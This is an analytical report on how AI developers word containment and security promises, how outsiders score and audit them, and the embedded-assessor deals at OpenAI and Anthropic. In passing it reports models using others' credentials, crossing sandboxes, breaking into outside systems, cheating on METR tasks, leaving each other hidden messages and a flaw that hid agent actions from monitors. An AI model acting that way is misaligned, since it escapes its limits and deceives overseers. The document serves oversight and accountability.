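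OpenAI plans to make what it calls adversarial auditing a core source of evidence for these cases. Auditor agents use a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, adjusting the tasks according to how the model responds. They have already found models using other people's credentials and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. OpenAI can also use these situations to test whether the safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour, so the results can support claims about containment and monitoring as well as alignment. It would need to repeat the tests for each new model and whenever someone changes the sandbox.

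## Writing the limits into a published policy

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal safety cases, so they have to judge the limits on its AI systems mainly by its public promises. A promise helps them only if they could tell when the company had broken it. Many security promises leave out details that readers would need to do this, such as which models are covered.

### Six questions to ask of a promise

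To check a promise, a reader needs to know whom it binds, what triggers it, what control or outcome it requires and by when, what exceptions it allows, and what evidence the company will publish.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes containment in the present tense: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." The tense is a strength, because the sentence is either true today or false, but "by default" leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU as responsible for complying with the relevant laws. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally", so they may not have covered the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026, which OpenAI never intended to release.

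The table compares one commitment from each of five developers on the same questions. The second column quotes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The last two columns quote Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, 2025 | xAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
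| Wording | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" | "high-risk internal deployment, not further development" | "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | "stolen by a motivated non-state actor" |
| Who is bound | Two named OpenAI companies | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
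| Trigger | External deployment, and some internal deployment | A model that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | A critical level in AI research or misalignment | A "critical" risk rating | None |
| Control or outcome | A sandbox and limits on outgoing traffic | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Deployment mitigations, possibly including limits on the model's access | Access for a few experts only, and protection from hacking and theft | Security that would stop this attacker |
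| By when | Already in place | Continuously | Before the internal deployment | Once Meta gives the rating | Already in place |
| Exceptions | Some, implied by "by default" | The specific measures may change | Further development | Anything infeasible or too costly | State attackers, by implication |
| Evidence | Model reports and system cards | Risk Reports, with redactions | A safety case reviewed inside the company | Nothing specific to security | Nothing specific to security |

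Meta's exception is the widest because it lets the company weigh protection against commercial cost without telling anyone how it weighed them. xAI clearly identifies the attacker it plans to defend against, but outsiders probably wouldn't learn that its security was inadequate until after a theft.

When other firms handle a model, it matters whom the developer's promise binds. Contractors at data-labelling firms got a key to Anthropic's unreleased model in April 2026, and several of that year's containment failures happened at outside evaluators. A promise about "our systems" may not cover either group.

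### Naming the control or naming the attacker

A policy can name specific controls, such as physical security keys for everyone who accesses the model weights. An auditor can check these in an afternoon. But a company may keep a listed control long after attackers have learned to get around it, or may have to amend its policy to replace that control with a better one.

Alternatively, a policy can name the attacker its protection must withstand and leave the choice of controls to the engineers. This wording stays current longer, but compliance with it is much harder to check.

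Anthropic has moved away from lists of detailed security controls. In October 2024 it replaced detailed requirements with outcomes so that it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. Its policy page separately described 17 groups of planned security controls, from hardware purchasing to fake model weights that act as bait, but called these descriptions "non-binding". By 2026 Anthropic considered lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, and which attackers that argument should cover.

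A policy that promises a good argument about risk gives engineers the most freedom but leaves outsiders the least to check. In one of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. The objection is mostly right about the procedure, since Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that third parties should ultimately judge.

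Defining a security commitment by the attacker it must stop works better for containing a model than for preventing theft of its weights. A company can't hire a hostile state's best hackers to test how it protects its weights, but it can test containment against its own model as often as it likes. A policy could promise that the company's strongest model, with its refusals disabled and instructions to escape, will fail to reach the internet in a stated number of attempts.

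The two styles also combine well. A company can commit to an outcome, publish its current controls, and allow itself to replace a control only with one at least as strong. Anthropic's promise of "equally or more robust measures" has roughly this form, although outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's judgment that a replacement is at least as robust.

### "Will", "should" and "aim to"

A company can commit to a list of security practices but word some of them too weakly to hold it to much. In the security part of its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it "will require" a list of practices for models at the High threshold. But in that list, changes to critical infrastructure "should" undergo approval by several people, and access to models "may" require additional approvals. One item is to "embrace" a set of security principles, and no auditor could show that a company had failed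 to do that.

The list is also in an appendix that OpenAI describes as illustrative, and OpenAI warns there against reading it as a definitive list of the safeguards it will apply. The text therefore supports two readings: a critic could cite "will require" as a commitment, and OpenAI could reply that the list is only "illustrative".

Leaving out dates has a similar effect. OpenAI promises to summarise findings from security audits publicly "periodically", so a reader who has seen no summary for a year can't say that OpenAI has broken this promise.

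A weaker verb such as "aim to" is sometimes more honest than "will". A company can promise to install a barrier, test it every month and publish the result, but it can't guarantee that nobody will ever steal its weights, because it doesn't control what attackers try. A sensible rule would be to use "will" for the company's own actions and "aim to" for results that also depend on someone else. Anthropic partly follows this rule in its policy. It promises to maintain its protections, but says only that it expects them to remain sufficient against attackers who keep adapting.

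### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that restricts its models may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this concern in their policies, but in quite different ways.

By default, OpenAI's requirements apply regardless of what other developers do. Section 4.3 of the 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

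This exception is fairly careful, partly because requiring OpenAI to keep stronger protection than the rival limits a downward spiral. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI normally requires 10 points of protection and a rival releases a similar model with 6. OpenAI could drop to 7. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 5 unless a third developer was lower still. The least careful developer with a comparable model therefore determines how far the others can lower their protection, and that developer may have no policy.

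In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

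An appendix covers three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, delaying development until it does. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay development.

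These clauses don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most likely case, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation. It has since added that it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so even in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

Anthropic used that freedom in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is some evidence that a company can act well without a binding promise. But Anthropic announced it in an essay by its chief executive, and the company can end it whenever it chooses unless one of the situations in the appendix applies.

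"Highly capable" means past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. This is thin evidence, but if that part was the threshold, the two clauses that can require a delay would have become much more relevant.

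Anthropic's clause about rivals requires "strong evidence" of their protection, and OpenAI's requires confirming that a competitor's safeguards are inadequate. Both conditions may always be hard to meet, because companies keep much of their security secret.

Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals lack them make more sense for some safeguards than for others. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a criminal gains little by stealing OpenAI's weights, and there is a case for spending less on guarding them. But if OpenAI's own agents broke into a hospital's network, the harm would be the same however careless other developers were. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework refers to "safeguards" in general, and OpenAI elsewhere uses that word to include security controls. The clause could therefore be read as covering containment, the limits on what OpenAI's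 agents can access or affect, and a better version would exclude it.

### Informing the public without helping attackers

Companies have good reason to withhold security details, because the details could help a thief. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap for similar reasons, but gives its full-time staff and its board the complete version.

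Much useful detail is fairly harmless to publish, though. Attackers gain little from learning that a company uses decoy weights if they don't know which weights are decoys. OpenAI could publish how many exceptions to its network block are in force without naming the services involved. Results are usually safer to publish than configurations. For example, a company could report that its agents escaped twice in 10,000 attempts this quarter and that it has closed both routes. The public would learn a good deal from this report, and attackers would learn mainly that those two routes no longer work.

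Anthropic's rule on redactions is a useful model. Since July 2026, Anthropic has required itself to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report, and it aims to give a brief reason. Readers then at least know where the gaps are. Without such a rule, they can't tell whether a company removed an embarrassing finding or had nothing to report.

### OpenAI's documents from 2023 to 2026

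OpenAI published its first framework in beta on 18 December 2023, calling it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). The company promised to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights by the time a model's risk, measured before mitigations, reached "high". The framework also limited development and deployment according to each model's risk scores.

Version 2, of 15 April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played little part in OpenAI's work. Under the beta, OpenAI had judged safeguards by retesting the model with them on, which it came to consider flawed. Under Version 2, it assesses how well each safeguard works. The change was an improvement, particularly for containment, because a model's score on a biology test doesn't show how well its sandbox works.

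OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills and planned to rely on continuous red-teaming instead, a change that looks worse in hindsight. Red-teaming finds weaknesses in safeguards but doesn't test whether people know what to do when a safeguard fails, as a drill does. A drill might have revealed beforehand the confusion that delayed the shutdown after the September 2026 breach.

Under Version 2, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

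OpenAI released the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework has a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

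The newer document also has firmer rules on changes, requiring OpenAI to record material updates and its reasons for them in a changelog, and to publish them within 30 days. But OpenAI's strictest commitment, to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, is only in the Preparedness Framework, not in the document that OpenAI designates as its framework under California law.

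On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. No new version had appeared by early December. The 2025 text still includes the statement that OpenAI has no models with Critical capabilities, three months after the company designated Astra as one. OpenAI may be taking its time to get the new version right, and its research practices changed a great deal in the meantime. But until it publishes the rewrite, readers have to piece together its current rules from announcements.

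### What stands only in a blog post

Nearly all of OpenAI's specific limits on what models can access are in those announcements and not in either framework.

| Promise or stated practice | Where OpenAI published it |
|---|---|
| Security controls for High models | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
| No further development at Critical without a suitable standard | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
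| Sandboxed execution with restricted outgoing traffic by default | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Strictest isolation for Astra research and all cyber-related workloads | Post, August 2026 |
| A pause unless staff can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Post, August 2026 |
| No live internet access in frontier training | Post, October 2026 |
| A stop order that takes effect within 35 seconds | Post, November 2026 |
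| An approved safety case for every research workload involving an agent | Post, November 2026 |

The posts are more useful than the frameworks for understanding how OpenAI contains its models, because they are specific and OpenAI could publish them within weeks of learning something. But each post describes only what the company was doing on one date. If OpenAI later restored internet access to some training runs, it would not break a rule in either framework or have to record the change in a changelog.

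A company can avoid this weakness and still make changes as quickly as it could in a post. It could state in its framework that it maintains a published containment standard and will announce and explain any change to that standard within 30 days. Engineers could then revise the standard as often as needed, and readers would see each revision.

### Anthropic's move from requirements to goals

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) retained the central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures. It assigned security and deployment standards to capability thresholds, and the company had to meet a standard before going further.

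Anthropic already wanted more flexibility after its first year under the policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had broken the letter of its rules in several small ways. For example, it finished one set of evaluations three days late because the team wanted more time to do them well. Anthropic judged that none of the breaches posed more than minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was trivial, but outsiders could tell exactly what the company had failed to do, which is harder under its current policy.

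Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic gives two reasons in the changelog of its current policy. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried more about large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards than about one employee stealing the model. For automated AI research, it thought the danger was mainly AI systems carrying out "autonomous internal sabotage", which doesn't require anyone to steal weights. This is a reasonable argument for worrying less about theft, but it also supports limiting what the models can reach inside the company, which the security standard didn't do.

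Anthropic rewrote the policy in Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. Version 3.4, of 8 July, keeps the rewrite's main structure. Anthropic now sets out its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and assesses its models in Risk Reports every three to six months.

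Anthropic lists containment in its column of industry recommendations. For AI systems that could sabotage the company they work in, it recommends that developers use compartments, restrictions and code review to prevent "excessive sabotage opportunities for AI models". In the column for its own plans, Anthropic promises to describe its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the containment recommendation, but says it can't guarantee this.

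The Risk Reports also give the limits some force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the security of weights and on sandboxing in training, evaluations and internal use. Under the policy, once Anthropic has described a safeguard in such a report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. So Anthropic can loosen a sandbox, but it has to tell readers if the change is noteworthy, generally in the next report, which might come six months later. This is still more than OpenAI promises for the practices in its posts.

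### The security goals on the roadmap

Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "ambitious but achievable". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic itself says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so the main penalty is embarrassment. The table lists the security-related goals from the roadmap and from *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and retired goals.

| Goal | Target date | Status in late November 2026 |
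|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April, with two projects |
| Work out what operating under extreme security would need and cost | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Substantive parts "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that links a model's outputs to particular weights | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved |
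| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with physical and platform security added in October |

The roadmap has worked reasonably well as a record. Anthropic logged the missed May deadline, explained why it moved the deadline, and corrected a typo in the new date. The company also promises to try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them. Outsiders can see all this without access to the company's systems.

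Outsiders can't see much of the substance. Anthropic grades its own progress, and "broadly achieved" is loose enough to allow a generous grade. The goal of a "strong majority" is especially hard to assess, and it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's remark on the same page that security depends on the weakest link. If the company made 15 of 20 listed improvements, it could fairly claim success, but an attacker would look for the five it hadn't made.

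The goals also mostly concern attackers who want to steal or tamper with models, though the plan for central records names AI systems as possible insiders, alongside people. These records would help Anthropic notice a model doing something it shouldn't, but would not reduce what the model can reach. Anthropic last revised the goals on 19 October, when it added two about policy proposals, one on embedded evaluators and one on the pace of AI development.

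### What the law requires in these documents

Two sets of rules now shape the policies that large developers publish. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 binds large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

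Commitment 6 of the EU code requires signatories to protect their most capable models well enough to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. They must also define a security goal that names the attackers their protection is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect. The goal must also take account of how capable the company's models are or soon will be. The duty ends when a company publishes a model's weights, and a model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

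This rule is good because it makes a company explain what its security is meant to achieve, but the public may not get to read that explanation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of the document the code requires. Its security chapter lists controls under headings such as "insider threats" but doesn't state how strong an outside attacker they should withstand. The full version may be more specific.

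Commitment 6 partly covers the model's own access. An appendix to the code lists protections against insider threats, including sandboxing, and treats models as one possible source of those threats, since a model could copy out its own weights or sabotage the company. This probably explains why OpenAI put its sentence about sandboxes in a row about staff. The protections still mainly concern the developer's own model and systems. An agent that attacked another company's website without copying out its weights would fall more naturally under the code's separate rules on safety mitigations, which don't prescribe a particular limit on access.

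SB 53 requires a company to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also describe how the company handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law covers the model's behaviour as well as theft, but it lets each company choose its own measures. A developer could meet the requirement to describe its approach by writing that it manages internal risk entirely by monitoring, with no limits on credentials or networks. The law is stricter about honesty. A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to describe and justify what it removes, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it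 follows the framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise has been broken.

Neither set of rules would require a company to publish a restriction as specific as OpenAI's October ban on live internet access in training. The legal minimum is well below what the most careful developers were voluntarily describing by late 2026.

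### The critics and the case for flexibility

Critics tend to agree that these policies have become better organised but make fewer enforceable promises. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered version 2 clearly better than the beta and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it found the safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and objected that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. It argued that without such a standard, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

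OpenAI promises to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it can choose the number each time and doesn't have to publish it. For containment, this means a sandbox that stops 99% of escape attempts and one that stops 99.999% could both pass.

The criticism of Anthropic is more about trust. In his other post on the new policy, thezvi credits the company for openly admitting that it would no longer keep its earlier promises. He still thinks that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's commitments. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision, so changing it did not break the company's own rules. But many readers had understood the promise to pause as firm, and rivals have little reason to match a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep.

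The companies have good reasons to want flexibility. Their controls go out of date, as OpenAI's sandboxes did in a single summer. Anthropic found that evaluating its models every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. A modest rule that a company will keep may also be better than a stricter one that it will abandon under pressure.

These are good reasons to let companies change the controls, but much weaker reasons to let them do so without disclosing the changes. A company can revise its sandbox every week and still publish, within a month, what it changed and whether the new version is stricter. Anthropic's duty to report changes in its safeguards partly achieves this, and OpenAI already accepts a similar duty for the text of one framework.

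### A clause that outsiders could check

OpenAI's sentence on sandboxes could answer all six questions without becoming very long. A company might write this, for example:

> From 1 March 2027, we will give our frontier models no route to the live internet during training or testing, and we will require the same of contractors and outside evaluators. Our head of security may approve exceptions of up to 14 days. Every three months we will publish the number of exceptions, the number of escape attempts in our tests, and the number that succeeded. We will announce and explain any change to this clause within 30 days.

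The clause covers the tests in which the July incident happened and the outside evaluators where other incidents happened. It names no product or setting that would help an attacker. It also lets engineers change any part of the sandbox as long as the result stays the same. The company would still count its own escapes and exceptions, and the policy would need to define "frontier models" elsewhere.

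The clause would not work for a coding agent that staff use every day, since it may need to read documentation on the web or download software. That agent would need a separate clause about its credentials, which might require that each agent has its own account, that its permissions expire within a day, and that it can't change the rules that limit it.

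## Checking from outside whether the limits are real

Suppose a company publicly promises that no model in training can reach the live internet. Whether that is true depends on settings on machines that only the company's staff can log in to, so outsiders need the company to give them access before they can check it.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The published framework | What the company has promised, and whether the wording is firm enough to break | Whether the company does it |
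| The company's reports on its models and safeguards | Whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Interviews and logs | What happened in a given period, and whether staff accounts match the records | Anything nobody logged, and any records nobody had time to read |
| Live tests of the controls | Whether the controls withstood particular attacks on particular dates | Other attacks, later versions and anything outside the agreed scope |

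### Scoring the published text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each score runs from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

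Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would still score only 54%.

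In the study, "containment" means security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from escaping with its own weights, so the scores provide little information about sandboxes or an agent's permissions. Amazon scored highest on containment, with 74%, for nearly three pages of detail that included named encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%.

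Stelling and colleagues separately scored whether each company offered proof that its containment measures were sufficient. Amazon led again, with 50%, because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves) to verify some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25%, and the other eight got 10% or less. This second score is closer to what an outsider wants to know, because a company can encrypt its weights and still leave the key where a thief could get it.

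A third score covered whether companies state how secure a model needs to be. Meta got 75% on this but only 10% for describing its measures, while OpenAI got 10% for stating the goal and 40% for the measures. A single overall grade does not show that the two companies would need to fix different things.

Some of the scores are out of date. The researchers gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 50% for its commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and the new version would probably score lower. Google DeepMind has since published version 3.1 of its framework. OpenAI hasn't changed the text of its Preparedness Framework since 2025, but it has added the Frontier Governance Framework.

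The researchers left out Anthropic's separate compliance framework from December 2025 because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index, compared eight companies' documents with the EU's code of practice in late 2025. It found that Anthropic clearly defined which attackers its security was meant to stop, but described its measures as high-level outcomes without measurable protocols. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, although Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had promised one in Seoul.

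The institute's index, which also covers evidence beyond frameworks, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. That lead means very little, because SaferAI's researchers scored each criterion in steps of 10 to 25 points and acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree.

### Good documents and bad practice

The two companies with the best scores both had serious containment failures in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months after the study, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems. These incidents suggest that a high score is weak evidence of good containment. They don't show that better frameworks make companies less safe, because these two companies also have some of the most capable models, run many dangerous tests and disclosed the incidents themselves.

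Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded companies' documents rather than their practice. A company would score badly if it had excellent security but a thin framework, and would score well with a detailed framework even if it ignored it. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also scored whether a company describes a process without judging the quality of that process, so a company could score well for promising outside audits and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI.

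The objection is right, but frameworks are still worth grading. If a company has promised nothing about its agents' network access, an outsider who learns that the agents had open internet access can't show that the company broke a promise. The scores also show what companies avoid promising. All twelve got 0% for committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, a commitment that matters a great deal once evaluators are working inside a company.

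### Checking a company's own reports

An outsider who reads a company's internal risk report can test its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers with only the report could notice a gap in an argument about sandboxes, but they could not detect a misconfigured sandbox.

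With more data, an outsider can also question whether the company has drawn the right conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements matter for security because a company that alone decides whether a model is just below a threshold can also postpone the stronger safeguards.

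Logs and interviews can reveal things that a company left out of its report, but an assessor who is given everything may still be unable to check most of it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

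### Testing the model or testing the controls

Testing a model shows little about the environment that is supposed to contain it. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to estimate the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270 hours, if it counted as success.

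METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour in internal use and that the company had shared what it found. By then, agents had been leaving one another messages on OpenAI's package server for about six weeks. METR could not have discovered those messages by testing the model through an interface. It acknowledged that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to know whether models are learning to evade monitoring. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

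A few weeks later, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring. They worked there from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also identified a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. If this worked, limiting an agent's permissions would have protected a company much less than it thought.

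This is probably the most useful outside evidence about OpenAI's controls, because the researchers examined the real system. But it dates quickly, since they tested the monitoring as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it had removed.

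### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The scopes of these agreements, described below, come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

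| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, by preliminary agreement, the monitoring system | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
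| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

The four assessments mostly concern alignment and monitoring. None appears to mainly test whether the sandbox or network perimeter holds, although a failure of that kind made outside assessment urgent. METR's monitoring work comes closest. A company can pass all four assessments and still have a package server with an open route to the internet.

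Apollo has announced unusually detailed terms for its work inside OpenAI. Its team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a training run had internet access for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

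OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack. This makes security harder to judge, because the decision in June not to stop the cyber evaluation depended on what on-call staff believed and told each other, which an assessor is more likely to find in messages than in model files.

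OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge, since few employees have to use a list of approved colleagues. Limited access can still be valuable. Two researchers working under fairly strict terms found serious flaws in three weeks that summer.

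OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and payment never depends on the results. OpenAI also reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. If the same payment terms apply to the new agreements, OpenAI may be paying some of the people who assess it. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

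Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

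### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, follow decisions and talk to staff directly. They will also be able to report incidents. But Anthropic concedes that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

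Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long run. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, so Accenture seems not to meet that standard. Accenture could still do the work well, but a harsh report might lose it other business with Anthropic as well as this contract.

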